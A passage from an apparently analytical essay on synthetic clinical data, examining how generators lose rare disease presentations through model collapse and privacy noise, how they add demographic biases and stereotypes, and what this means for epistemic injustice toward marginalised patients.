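The worse program looks perfect, and the better one seems to raise 30 false alarms. A fairness check would also miss the gap between men and women. If the doctors missed only 10 of every 100 heart attacks in men, the first program's true sensitivity would be 90 per cent for men and 60 per cent for these women, but measured against the records it would be 100 per cent for both.

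Bad records also distort Byskov's condition, because they affect who seems to have relevant knowledge. If some of the 40 women insisted they did not have reflux, they were right, but anyone who checked the files would conclude that such patients are unreliable. The Polyphony's *Whose Body is it Anyway?* (2025) quotes the writer Maya Dusenbery on a similar vicious circle, in which doctors do not take women's symptoms seriously because they know less about women's health problems, and know less because they do not take the symptoms seriously.

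Hummel's framework partly allows for this. He accepts that "ground truth", the answers developers test a system against, depends on human decisions about what counts as disease. Once people have settled the categories, he sees nothing suspect in using AI to track them. But the cleaner's hospital had the right category and applied it wrongly to some women. His two stages do not clearly separate a bad concept from a good one that doctors apply badly, and the two problems need different remedies. For heart attacks, researchers could give every patient with possible symptoms the same blood test for heart damage, whatever the first doctor suspected.

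Fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, is a harder case. It is partly defined by complaints that persist while the established tests find nothing, so researchers cannot check a patient's account against a test in the same way. Hummel uses this example to concede that insisting on evidence of epistemic injustice can itself be an epistemic injustice, if the accepted kinds of evidence leave out what only the patients can report. Injustice can also keep people from noticing what they ought to be looking for. Bortolotti likewise warns against making marginalised people prove discrimination by the standards of the dominant culture. Hummel answers that people can broaden their idea of evidence but cannot do without it.

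Synthetic data could make bad records harder to detect, because a generator scores higher on fidelity when it copies a hospital's mistakes. Researchers can follow up real patients. If a woman sent home with a diagnosis of reflux comes back weeks later with a damaged heart, someone can connect the two visits. A synthetic patient's later visits come from the same generator as the first. These points are inferred from how generators work, and no clinical evidence is offered for them here, but they are a good reason to test on real patients whose diagnoses have been checked independently.

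### Evidence that would settle the charge

A study of the triage software could begin with that blood test. Researchers would compare the doctors with two versions of the software, one trained only on real records and one trained with synthetic records added. They would report the results for each group of patients. If both versions made the same errors, any injustice would come from medical AI in general, not from synthetic data. The researchers could then add patients' own descriptions of their symptoms to see whether predictions improved. If they did, that would show that the patients had relevant knowledge the software had not used. If predictions did not improve, Byskov's condition would probably fail for that question, unless the researchers had collected the descriptions on a form that left no room for what patients wanted to say.

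A different experiment could separate prejudice from automation bias. Researchers could show doctors written cases with identical symptoms and the same low score, and randomly describe the patient as a night cleaner or an executive. If doctors overruled the score for 40 per cent of the executives and 39 per cent of the cleaners, there would be little sign of prejudice, even if they missed many heart attacks. If the figures were 40 and 15 per cent, the patient's job would be affecting their decisions. That alone would not prove prejudice, because some doctors might believe that executives have more heart attacks, so the researchers should also ask the doctors how likely each patient was to be exaggerating.

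Nielsen and colleagues recommend studying both the patient's experience of the consultation and the clinician's prejudices. Many published cases rest on only an observer's or the patient's point of view. Some research now examines the professionals' side. *Stigma, race, and testimonial injustice in mental health detention* is about people who carry out compulsory psychiatric assessments in Britain, and recommends tools to help them notice when they dismiss Black men's accounts. Interviews with professionals are useful, but they may miss prejudices that the professionals don't know they have.

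Evidence for a charge of structural epistemic injustice would come from the clinic's written protocol, how often staff overruled the score and for which patients, and which patients managed to get a second opinion. To support a charge against a developer who simulates patients' speech, a critic would need to know whether the developer consulted any of those patients and what it did with their answers.

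If a large study found the software equally accurate for every group when checked against independent diagnoses, and doctors equally willing to overrule it for every group, that would be strong evidence against a charge of testimonial injustice in that clinic. Patients could still complain that they had no say in what the software looks for, which belongs to Hummel's first stage. Without such a study, the hospital has no more proof than its critics. Hummel accepts deference to medical AI only on good evidence, as with any diagnostic test, so a lack of proof of injustice does not give a hospital reason to believe the score over the patient.

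## Does synthetic generation smooth out disease, and whose disease?

In laboratory experiments, generators lose unusual forms of disease. Whether this mostly affects marginalised patients depends on who has those forms, and no study appears to have tested the question in a clinic that uses synthetic data.

### How rare presentations disappear

Chance alone can remove a rare presentation, as in the example of the ten patients. If one patient in 1,000 has it, a random sample of 1,000 records has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999 to the power 1,000) of containing no such patient. Some other samples will contain too many, and the average share across many samples is still one in 1,000. Chance is therefore not biased against rare cases, but once their number reaches zero, it stays there until someone adds new patients who have the presentation.

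The way generators produce output does create such a bias. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and developers usually stop it from drawing on the whole list because improbable words often lead to nonsense. Suppose that, in a note about a heart attack, a model gives "chest" a probability of 97 per cent and "jaw" 3 per cent. A "temperature" setting of 0.7 raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales them, which cuts "jaw" to about 0.7 per cent. A "top-p" setting of 0.95 keeps only the most likely words, up to the point where their probabilities total 95 per cent. "Chest" reaches that on its own, so the model never writes "jaw". Real notes can mention jaw pain in many ways, so the loss is seldom this complete. Image generators use a similar technique called the truncation trick, which Koul and colleagues list among the causes of amplified bias. The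 developer draws the generator's random input only from the middle of its range, which makes the images cleaner but more alike. Mode collapse narrows the output further, and strict privacy protection can also remove unusual records.

These effects can appear after a single round of generation. In *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models*, Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues (2026) created synthetic hospital patients for NHS England, and the language model GPT-4o gave nearly all of them a penicillin allergy. The team solved this by drawing each patient's allergy at random according to national figures and putting the result in the prompt. In *CheXGenBench*, Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) trained eleven image generators on 237,388 chest X-rays and found that even the best struggled with the rarer conditions.

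Developers can override the bias if they know what to ask for. *SynGP500* (2025) describes synthetic Australian general practice notes whose cases come from the medical curriculum, however rare they are. Poulett and colleagues likewise chose their patients' reasons for admission from a list. But if the list gives only "heart attack", the language model still generates the symptoms.

Repeated training on generated data makes the losses worse. The standard reference is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024). *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) quotes two stages defined in an earlier version of that paper. In early model collapse, a model starts "losing information about the tails of the distribution", meaning the rare cases. In late collapse, it merges distinct patterns until its output bears little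 resemblance to the original data.

Chance and bias both contribute to the loss of rare presentations. Suppose a generator learns from 1,000 records and writes 1,000 new ones, the next generator learns only from those, and so on. By chance alone, the probability that a one-in-1,000 presentation has vanished rises from 37 per cent in the first set of records to about 53 per cent in the second and 69 per cent in the fourth. Bias works faster. The generator in the hypothetical hospital cut the share of heart attacks without chest pain from 3 per cent to 1. If each successor also cut the share by two-thirds, it would be 0.3 per cent after two rounds and 0.04 per cent after four.

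### Four generations without real data

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, ran the largest medical test of this process, using more than 800,000 synthetic items. They were concerned that AI now drafts many clinical notes, which then enter the records that developers use to train the next AI. To imitate this, they trained a first model on real data and had it produce synthetic data. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the synthetic data alone, and repeated this until they had four further generations. Because each generation started from a fresh copy, any decline came from the data and not from overtraining one model.

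| Real data at the start | Model | Change by the fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| 216,307 chest X-ray reports | GPT-2 | Different words used: 12,078 to about 200 |
| 790 notes from several specialties | GPT-2 | Different medical terms: 656 to 222 |
| 9,464 sets of discharge instructions | GPT-2 medium | Useful instructions per 1,000 words: 7.89 to 1.18 |
| 1,000 glaucoma notes from Beijing | Qwen3-8B | Terms for types of glaucoma: down 78.5% |
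| 9,781 chest X-rays with reports | R2GenGPT | Reports that were unique: 96.2% to 0.9% |
| 5,534 chest X-rays | A diffusion model | Male share of images: 53% to 70% |

Rare findings were affected most. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled X-ray reports, which mostly mentioned pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts. Counting distinct words would not always have revealed the damage. The vocabulary of the glaucoma notes more than tripled, but the new words were largely irrelevant.

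The most alarming result came from R2GenGPT, which generates reports from X-rays. Every generation used the same real X-rays, and only the training reports were synthetic, yet by the end the model produced nearly the same reassuring text whatever the image showed. False reassurance, a report of "no acute findings" when the patient had a critical one, rose from 13.3 to 40.3 per cent.

Other figures from this experiment conflict. According to the main text, the model's detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) fell from 82 to 30 per cent, but a caption describes detection of this condition as unusually resilient. Elsewhere the model reports a pneumothorax in 95.2 per cent of all images, up from 34.2 per cent. The paper also gives 95.2 per cent as the share of reports that called the image normal, although a normal image would not show a pneumothorax. Perhaps the software counted some mentions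 of "no pneumothorax" as positive findings. The share of normal reports starts at 40.1 per cent in the text but 60 per cent in a caption. The overall safety score falls by 70 per cent in the text but 55 per cent in a caption, whose scores (0.843 and 0.381) match the smaller fall. These discrepancies make the exact rates of missed disease unreliable, but they do not cast doubt on the loss of variety, which was enormous.

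The X-ray generator also lost less common conditions, including pneumonia, and the patients in its images became more uniformly middle-aged and more male. The male share rose by 17 percentage points over four rounds. Chance cannot explain this, because with 5,534 images in each generation, random sampling would typically shift the share by less than 1.5 points. But the generator did not label its images with sex or age, so the team had to infer both from the images, and this probably became less reliable as the images got worse.

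He and colleagues also trained diagnostic classifiers on 5,000 real or 5,000 synthetic X-rays and tested them on 500 real ones. Training on synthetic X-rays gave worse results for most conditions, with an AUC 0.13 lower for lung lesions and 0.08 lower for both fractures and fluid around the lungs. Adding 4,000 synthetic X-rays to 1,000 real ones did not consistently help. Moroianu and colleagues, by contrast, saw clear gains from synthetic X-rays, and Dutt and colleagues also report that they help classification. The difference may come from the generators, since RoentGen-v2 followed detailed prompts, whereas He and colleagues' generator took no instructions and made images only 128 pixels wide. With 500 test images, the results for rarer findings may also depend on a few patients.

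Finally, two physicians edited 100 AI-written discharge summaries, four for each of 25 patients, until they were fit to use. They did not know which generation of the model had written each one. They changed 57 per cent of the text when the model had learned from real summaries, 65 per cent after one round of synthetic training, and about 88 per cent after two or three rounds. The decline is clear, but a hospital would be unlikely to use even the model trained on real summaries, since more than half of its text needed changing.

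### What real data changes

A closed loop without any real data is an extreme case. AMIE's training, for example, combined simulated dialogues with real transcripts. Hospitals also keep their old records, and doctors correct at least some of what AI drafts. In practice, contamination may happen more gradually, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly object that many prominent studies of model collapse unrealistically delete all earlier data after each round. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, though the much larger Qwen3-8B also deteriorated.

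The first generation matters more than the fourth to a developer who uses synthetic data only once. After one round, the notes from several specialties had lost only 4 per cent of their overall vocabulary but 29 per cent of their medical terms. That is a serious loss, but the model had only 632 notes to learn from, and a review, *Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text* (2025), found that generators trained on small collections write less varied text. Ortuño and colleagues, with far more data, found a milder version of the problem after a single round. Leaving out diagnoses that affected fewer than 5 per cent of patients cut the typical relative error in how common each diagnosis was from 0.65 to 0.46.

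Keeping some real data in each round should stop a presentation from disappearing altogether. Suppose that 3 per cent of real heart attacks lack chest pain, and that every generator cuts the share it learns from to a third. If real records make up a fraction r of each new training set, the share s in that set follows

s(next) = r × 3% + (1 − r) × s/3

With no real records, s falls towards zero. It settles at 1 per cent when a quarter of the records are real, at 1.8 per cent when half are, and at about 2.5 per cent when three quarters are. Real records keep the share from falling to zero, but it stays below 3 per cent as long as any synthetic records remain and the generators stay biased.

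He and colleagues tried this remedy on X-ray reports, using GPT-2 and 5,000 reports per round. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between when it predicts the next word of a real report, so lower is better. It started at about 5.4. After four rounds it was 211.5 with no real reports (varying widely), 8.2 with a quarter real, 6.8 with half and 6.2 with three quarters, so the first quarter made by far the biggest difference. The model trained on a quarter real reports predicted real reports quite well again, but its own reports were still monotonous, with a vocabulary of only 43 words, fewer than the 62 used by the model trained on none. For images, a mixture with half real images brought the male share back to 52.6 per cent, but the distortion in age shrank by only about a quarter even when three quarters of the images were real.

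Their second remedy, generating more synthetic data, failed. Increasing the number of reports to 25,000 by the last round raised perplexity to 346.6, although the vocabulary grew slightly, to 84 words. With larger sets of images, the male share reached 74.2 per cent.

The third remedy, filtering, kept the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and favoured unusual real reports. When a quarter of the reports were real, filtering raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93 but hardly changed perplexity. Filtered images with a quarter real data came close to the quality of unfiltered images with half real data.

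Filtering can also speed up smoothing, because a synthetic patient who looks unlike the real records may be a rare case rather than an error. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) study institutions, such as hospitals, that check synthetic data against their own small, unrepresentative collections. They prove, for data that follow a bell curve, that selecting the records closest to a local ideal eventually eliminates all variety, even if the institution never deletes its real data. In their experiments, the loss of variety was smaller when several institutions built a joint reference without sharing raw records. He and colleagues partly guard against the problem by seeking out unusual real reports, but a hospital cannot do this for patients it has never recorded.

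Without such selection, keeping the old data protects much better against collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that accumulating real and synthetic data avoids collapse rather than merely delaying it. Qiao and colleagues give the exact result for a measurement with a bell-shaped distribution, such as blood pressure. If each round adds n records to all the earlier ones, the expected variance settles at sin(π/√n) ÷ (π/√n) of its original value, which is 99 per cent for n = 200 and 84 per cent for n = 10. If each round replaces the earlier records, the variance falls to zero.

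Other theorists are less reassuring. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports that training on a mix of real and synthetic data generally still causes some loss of performance unless the synthetic fraction shrinks towards zero. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) finds that accumulating data protects well-behaved models but that others can still collapse badly. Some of this disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues count eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any rise in average error to the disappearance of rare cases. They consider the most catastrophic predictions avoidable but take seriously the threat to rare cases, which matter most for patients with unusual symptoms.

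Counting the rare cases in a synthetic dataset can be misleading. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained generators on small pictures of clothing, mixing in new real pictures at every round and adding some random disturbance to the synthetic ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their original share. The category had gained poor pictures of other items and lost realistic pictures of bags. If the same can happen with patients, a synthetic dataset could contain the right number of women with heart attacks but few whose symptoms resemble those of real women.

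No independent team appears to have repeated He and colleagues' experiments or published a rebuttal. Shih (2026), in *Clinical Model Autophagy*, builds on them and warns that AI could gradually rewrite serious disease as harmless. But the main example, a cancer scan that a future model describes as normal, is a thought experiment, and Shih calls the clinical consequences speculative. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, also treat the idea that bias is amplified through successive stages of data preparation as useful but not yet established empirically.

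### How the same loss can hurt one group more

Smoothing can harm one group far more than another even if the software treats everyone with the same symptoms alike. Suppose group A has 900 of a region's 1,000 heart attacks and group B has 100. In group A, 5 per cent of heart attacks are atypical, and in group B, 40 per cent. The triage software catches 90 per cent of typical heart attacks in both groups, but training it on synthetic data reduces the share of atypical ones it catches from 60 to 30 per cent.

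| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Atypical heart attacks | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Sensitivity before smoothing | 88.5% | 78% | 87.5% |
| Sensitivity after smoothing | 87% | 66% | 84.9% |
| Additional heart attacks missed | 13.5 | 12 | 25.5 |

Group B loses 12 points and group A only 1.5. Group B has a tenth of the heart attacks but nearly half of the additional missed ones. A hospital that watches only the total would see a drop of about two and a half points and might accept it in return for better privacy or lower costs.

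Each group's loss is its share of atypical cases multiplied by the fall in sensitivity for those cases, which is 0.05 × 30 for group A and 0.40 × 30 for group B. The gap arises even if the software has no data on group membership, and a patient in group A with an atypical heart attack is just as badly off as one in group B. The size of the gap depends on the difference between the groups' shares of atypical cases. If 30 per cent of group A's heart attacks were atypical instead of 5 per cent, group A would lose 9 points and group B 12, and if the shares were equal, smoothing would cause no gap.

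### Who has the atypical presentations

The argument that smoothing is unjust therefore needs evidence that atypical presentations are more common in marginalised groups. Several writers more or less assume that they are. Koul and colleagues say that model collapse disproportionately affects under-represented populations, and He and colleagues warn that losing rare information could worsen health inequities. Neither team measured how often atypical presentations occur in different groups.

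Heart attacks offer some support. Doctors have long known from ordinary care that heart attacks without chest pain are more common in women, older people and people with diabetes. But chest pain is still the most common symptom in women, and the sexes differ far less than groups A and B do. Age and diabetes also affect rich and powerful people. A retired male judge with diabetes could have the same painless heart attack as the hypothetical cleaner, and smoothing would make the software miss his too.

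Skin disease may be a stronger case, because what counts as atypical depends partly on whom medicine has studied. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so a rash that looks ordinary to a Black patient can look atypical to a doctor who learned from pictures of White patients. Melanoma is much rarer in Black people, but when it occurs, it is far more likely to be on the palms or soles or under the nails. A generator trained mainly on data from White patients would have few examples of melanoma in those places.

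Some atypical patients belong to powerful groups. Doctors can overlook breast cancer, osteoporosis and eating disorders in men because they associate these conditions with women. A marginalised group can also have a typical presentation and still get poor care. In the United States, most people with sickle cell disease are Black, and textbooks describe its characteristic attacks of severe pain. Even if a generator reproduced those attacks accurately, staff could still suspect a patient of seeking drugs and delay pain relief, and smoothing would not be the cause of that delay.

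Ortuño and colleagues' results also suggest that rarity matters more than group membership. The distortions in their synthetic patients were linked to how common a diagnosis was, not to how strongly it was associated with one sex. Prostate and cervical cancer, which each affect only one sex, were reproduced relatively well. Their generator produced too many women, whereas He and colleagues' produced too many men, so synthetic data does not always underrepresent women. Neither study examined race, income or language in this way.

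Past misdiagnosis can also make a group look more typical than it is. If 40 of group B's 100 heart attacks were atypical and doctors mistook half of those 40 for reflux, the records would show 20 atypical cases out of 80, or 25 per cent instead of 40 per cent.

Patients can also describe a typical disease in atypical words. Someone who speaks English as a second language may call ordinary chest pain "heaviness" or "wind". A chatbot trained on text from a generator with a shrunken vocabulary might not recognise what she means. This is an inference from experiments on clinical notes written by doctors, not on patients' own speech, but it suggests that counting only atypical symptoms could underestimate the harm to people like her.

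## Do new biases make the resulting models worse for some patients?

Generators can add errors that are not in their source records, and in several laboratory experiments these errors made the resulting models worse for one group of patients. But the same generator has also narrowed the gap between groups, and sometimes reversed it, so it is hard to predict which patients will be worse off.

Errors that a generator adds are usually easier to find than biases it copies from real data. A developer can look for added errors by comparing the synthetic records with the real ones, but finding a copied bias requires asking whether the hospital treated its patients fairly.

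Ramachandranpillai, Sikder and colleagues (2024), in *Bt-GAN*, measured how much bias one generator adds. They used 33,798 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, the Boston database that Marchesi and colleagues also used. They trained simple models on the real records, on synthetic records from HealthGAN, a well-known generator, and on synthetic records from Bt-GAN, their own generator, which they designed to be fair. The table gives each model's AUC for White patients minus its AUC for Black patients, so a positive number means that the model works better for White patients.

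| Prediction | Real records | HealthGAN | Bt-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.030 | 0.150 | 0.012 |
| Death in hospital | 0.043 | 0.082 | 0.001 |
| Stay of more than 3 days | −0.003 | −0.104 | 0.000 |
| Stay of more than 7 days | −0.005 | −0.076 | −0.013 |

HealthGAN widened the gap in every row. Models trained on its data became worse for Black patients at predicting deaths and for White patients at predicting long stays. Overall accuracy barely reflected these changes. For deaths in intensive care, it was 92.1 per cent with real records, 91.3 with HealthGAN and 91.5 with Bt-GAN, so a hospital comparing the two generators on accuracy would have seen almost no difference.

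### Groups that come out too small

A generative adversarial network learns to match a dataset as a whole, so it can get the size of a small group wrong with little effect on the overall match. Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data*, ran HealthGAN ten times on an extract of MIMIC-III, each time with a different 70 per cent of the real records. On average, the share of Black patients fell by a third, from 9.9 per cent of the real records to 6.5 per cent of the synthetic ones, while the share of White patients rose from 71.2 per cent to 75.5. Group size does not fully explain the loss, because the share of Asian patients rose from 2.8 per cent to 3.3.

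A 2021 study found that synthetic records represent groups unequally, but it did not test any models trained on them. In 2022, a team that included some of the same researchers trained models on real and synthetic records to predict death within 30 days, then tested them on real records. Models trained on real data caught a larger share of the deaths among White patients than among Black patients. Training on synthetic data narrowed that gap in almost every run, and reversed it in some, even though Black patients' share of the records had fallen by a third. In a second dataset, on cardiovascular disease, women's share of the records changed by only half a percentage point, yet models trained on synthetic data had a gap between the sexes that was almost absent with real data. Counting a group's records therefore does not show how well a model will work for that group.

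Bhanot and colleagues treat even the narrower gap as a fault, because they want synthetic data to substitute faithfully for real data. A researcher who used these records to check whether mortality models disadvantage Black patients might wrongly conclude that they do not. Averages over several runs can also mislead. If one run favours White patients by ten points and the next favours Black patients by ten, the average gap is zero, but a hospital that trains its software on data from either run gets an unfair model.

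In *MedEqualizer*, Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the shares of finer groups, such as Asian women over 80, in synthetic and real records. They called a group highly under-represented if its share fell by more than a fifth in the synthetic records. Each of three generators trained on MIMIC-III left 21 to 25 groups highly under-represented, but the groups differed by generator. CTGAN produced too few older White women who survived and far too many Black men who died. According to one passage in the paper, HealthGAN produced far too few Black patients who died, but another passage describes its numbers for Black men who died as fairly proportionate. If the first passage is right, a model trained on CTGAN's records might overestimate Black men's risk of death and one trained on HealthGAN's might underestimate it.

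Salarian and colleagues' remedy starts with every combination of sex, race and age that has fewer than 150 real patients. The software generates extra records for each combination, keeps those that a classifier cannot easily tell from real ones, and retrains the generator on the real data plus these records. The number of highly under-represented groups fell from 25 to 12, from 24 to 13 and from 21 to 16 for the three generators, but Salarian and colleagues did not test whether predictions also improved. The filter may also favour the most typical members of each small group, which would add to the smoothing.

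### What privacy protection does to small groups

Some generators offer a precise guarantee called differential privacy. An algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding one patient's record can make any given result at most 10.5 per cent more likely. Someone who studies the output can therefore learn very little about whether that patient was in the hospital's files. The algorithm does this by adding random noise. For a simple count, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 patients at this ε.

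The noise is equally large for every group, because it has to hide any one person, whichever group she belongs to. An error of 14 is about half a per cent of a count of 3,000 men with a symptom. But if 9 women with diabetes had jaw pain during a heart attack, the noisy count could easily be 20, and there is about a one in five chance that it would be zero or less, in which case the generator would produce no such women. A weaker privacy guarantee distorts these small counts less, because with ε at 1 the standard deviation of the noise is only 1.4 patients.

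When a neural generator is trained privately, the program usually limits how far any one record can change the network, then adds noise to each update. The limit affects unusual patients most, because their records would otherwise change the network most. No design can entirely avoid this problem, because the privacy guarantee requires the output to be nearly the same with or without any given patient. If only one person in the files has a certain presentation, a strongly private generator cannot reliably reproduce it.

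It is less clear that this makes the resulting models unfair. Bhanot and colleagues report that when Cheng and colleagues tested differentially private generators on images in 2021, the synthetic images were less useful than real ones, but group fairness showed no consistent trend. The newer medical evidence is limited. The strictly private generator in Callender and colleagues' trial produced too few Black participants, but it differed from the other three generators in more than its privacy. *Assessment of differentially private synthetic data for utility and fairness* notes that earlier researchers advised against using synthetic data to train or evaluate tools for real-world use, although such data can open sensitive records to research.

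### Patients who could not exist, and patients who go missing

A synthetic data generator can match how common each trait is among patients and still misrepresent how often traits occur together. Suppose that 40 per cent of a hospital's 10,000 heart attack patients are women, 30 per cent have diabetes and 3 per cent had no chest pain. If half of the 300 patients without chest pain are women with diabetes, there are 150 such women. A generator that matched all three percentages but treated the traits as unrelated would produce only 36 (40% × 30% × 3% of 10,000), about three quarters fewer.

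Real generators learn many of the links between columns but miss some. Lee, Hajisharif and Johnson (2025), in *The ontological politics of synthetic data*, call the resulting errors "intersectional hallucinations". They made synthetic versions of US census data from 1990. One version had 259 husbands recorded as female, compared with one in the real data. It also had 333 people recorded as both single and a husband or wife. It had no widowed women working in technical support, although the real data included some. In another version, the number of countries of origin fell from 40 to 31. Yet the synthetic data reproduced the combination of age, income and sex well, so the same dataset could be sound for one question and useless for another.

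Lee and colleagues argue that developers can never remove all such errors, because synthetic data must differ from the original to be synthetic, so somebody must decide which combinations matter. A table with 20 columns has 190 pairs of columns, 1,140 sets of three and 15,504 sets of five, so a developer can check only some of them. The developer may well not think to check the set that describes the hypothetical cleaner.

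Their data was not medical. In health data, strange combinations of values are extremely common but often do little harm. Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues (2025) tested seven generators on 12 large health datasets in *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*. They counted a synthetic record as a hallucination if it had no exact match in the full population, and the median rate was 99.1 per cent. These records include impossible patients, such as a woman with prostate cancer, but also plausible patients who don't exist. Twenty yes-or-no columns allow more than a million combinations, so most detailed records will match nobody.

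For most generators, a higher rate of hallucination did not make predictions worse. In the worst case, raising the share of hallucinated records from 0% to 100% would lower AUC by an estimated 0.02. Models trained on synthetic records were still often worse than models trained on real ones. With one common method, the median loss of AUC ranged from 0.016 for Ontario births to 0.187 for Canadian Covid cases. Something other than the hallucination rate must explain most of that loss. AUC was also measured across all patients together, so it could miss a large loss for patients with a rare combination of characteristics.

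### Stereotypes in generated notes

Language models can add a different kind of error, because they bring in associations from text unrelated to the hospital. Zack and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 exaggerated links between certain diseases and demographic groups when it invented patients. In *Almost Clinical*, Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on British mental health records. They gave the language models Llama and Mistral 12,960 patient stories and had them write four kinds of document for each. Every story came in three versions, identical except for ethnicity: White British, Afro-Caribbean, and first-generation Afro-Caribbean.

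Marijuana appeared 25 times in Llama's White British documents and 1,189 times in its two Afro-Caribbean versions combined. Halving the second count to allow for the two versions gives a ratio of about 24 to 1. For cocaine, the counts were 259 and 1,857, or about 3.6 to 1 after the same adjustment. In Mistral's documents, marijuana appeared 26 and 77 times, an adjusted ratio of about 1.5 to 1, so the size of the disparity depended heavily on the generator.

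These are counts of words, so a note that a patient denies using cocaine would count too. The mentions were also uncommon. Llama used "marijuana" about three times per hundred Afro-Caribbean documents. The figures by ethnicity leave out "cannabis", the usual British word, which Llama used more than three times as often as "marijuana". But the stories differed only in ethnicity, so the pattern is good evidence of a stereotype. The ratios may not hold for the leading models of 2026, which are far larger than both of these.

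Sharoff and colleagues did not train a clinical model on these notes. A model trained on them might associate Afro-Caribbean patients with drug use, and a doctor who saw its warning might doubt a patient's account of her pain, much as Kathryn's doctors did. Errors that involve no stereotype can also endanger a particular group. A professor of mental health nursing who checked a sample of the notes found that the models sometimes prescribed valproate to women of child-bearing age, who should generally avoid it. A prescribing tool trained on such notes could put these women at risk.

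### Generators built to be fair

Bt-GAN, which nearly closed the racial gaps in the table above, first trains normally while the software records which groups the generator produces too rarely. Further training gives those groups more weight and penalises the generator for the mutual information between a synthetic record and the patient's ethnicity, a measure of how much the record reveals about ethnicity. Finally, the software discards records that look unrealistic.

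The penalty pushes the model towards predicting death equally often for Black and White patients, which is fair only if both groups are equally likely to die. If 12 per cent of Black patients and 9 per cent of White patients die because the hospital admits Black patients later, a model that predicts 10 per cent for both will underestimate Black patients' risk of death. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues recognise a version of this problem when they warn against forcing equality between age groups, and they recommend asking healthcare experts which traits the penalty should cover.

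*Fairness-Optimized Synthetic EHR Generation for Arbitrary Downstream Predictive Tasks* (Tarek, Poulain and Beheshti, 2024) describes a generator that lets the developer choose the measure of fairness. Training lowers L + λF, where L is the generator's usual error, F is the chosen measure of unfairness, and λ sets how much fairness counts. In one experiment, the researchers trained models to predict death, using 2,500 real records either alone or with added records. The table shows sensitivity in the worst-served ethnic group and disparate impact, which is the ratio between two groups' rates of predicted deaths, where 1 means equal rates. The F1 score combines missed deaths and false alarms, and higher is better.

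| Training data | Worst-group sensitivity | Disparate impact | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records only | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| With repeated real minority records | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| With 2,500 ordinary synthetic records | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| With 2,500 fairness-optimised records | 0.75 | 1.20 | 0.49 |

Ordinary synthetic records cut the worst-served group's sensitivity by two thirds. Disparate impact did not reveal this drop, because a model can miss most deaths in every group at the same rate. The optimised records raised sensitivity well above its original level but probably also increased false alarms, since the F1 score did not rise with it. The second row is puzzling because repeating real records should not do so much damage. This suggests that almost any change to the training data disrupted this particular model.

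The method also failed in some tests. With only 1,000 real records, the optimised data did not improve worst-group sensitivity (0.44 against 0.48). On a paediatric dataset with 2,500 real records, sensitivity stayed at 0.06 and the F1 score fell from 0.36 to 0.10. Tarek and colleagues suspect that the paediatric dataset was a poor fit for their generator.

Simpler methods may work better for small groups. On non-medical census data, *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (2024) found that a generator built from decision trees worked consistently even for a group of fewer than 200 people, and improved fairness without making predictions less useful.

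### Why the studies disagree

The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. In *FairTabGen*, Nagesh, Shakibhamedan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 200 real hospital records and prompted it to write more, with instructions about fairness. The share of Black patients rose from 18 to 49 per cent. Models trained on the resulting data predicted long hospital stays at almost the same rate for Black and White patients, with a gap of 0.001 compared with 0.065 for models trained on real data. But their AUC on real patients' records was only 0.644, compared with 0.851 for models trained on real data. Tossing a coin for each patient would also close the gap in prediction rates, so reporting only that gap would make a poor model look successful.

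Two measures of fairness can also conflict. In the same comparison, an older generator called DECAF cut the gap in predicted long stays to 0.012 and kept AUC at 0.816. But switching only the patient's recorded race then changed the prediction by an average of 0.097, up from 0.042. For a patient with a dangerous illness, the model's sensitivity in her own group is usually more informative than either measure.

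The share of real data also matters. Bhanot and colleagues, like Nagesh and colleagues, trained their models on synthetic records alone, whereas Marchesi, Ktena, Moroianu and their respective colleagues got favourable results by adding synthetic patients to real ones. Real records preserve some of what the generator loses, as they did in He and colleagues' repeated rounds of training. But they do not guarantee a good result. Tarek and colleagues did not get one even though half of the records in their mixture were real.

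A generator needs enough patients to learn from, and 200 or 1,000 seem to have been too few in these experiments. But with hundreds of thousands of patients, as in Ortuño and colleagues' diabetes study, adding synthetic data may not improve the downstream model. Synthetic data probably helps most in between, when one group is small but the generator can learn from other patients who resemble it. The favourable studies fit this description fairly well, but it excludes patients whose illness looks different from everyone else's.

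Results also vary between generators, and between runs of the same generator, which makes them harder to interpret. *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care* found that no generator was best at fidelity, usefulness and privacy together, and that the best choice depended on the dataset. A good result from a single run of one generator may be due to chance.

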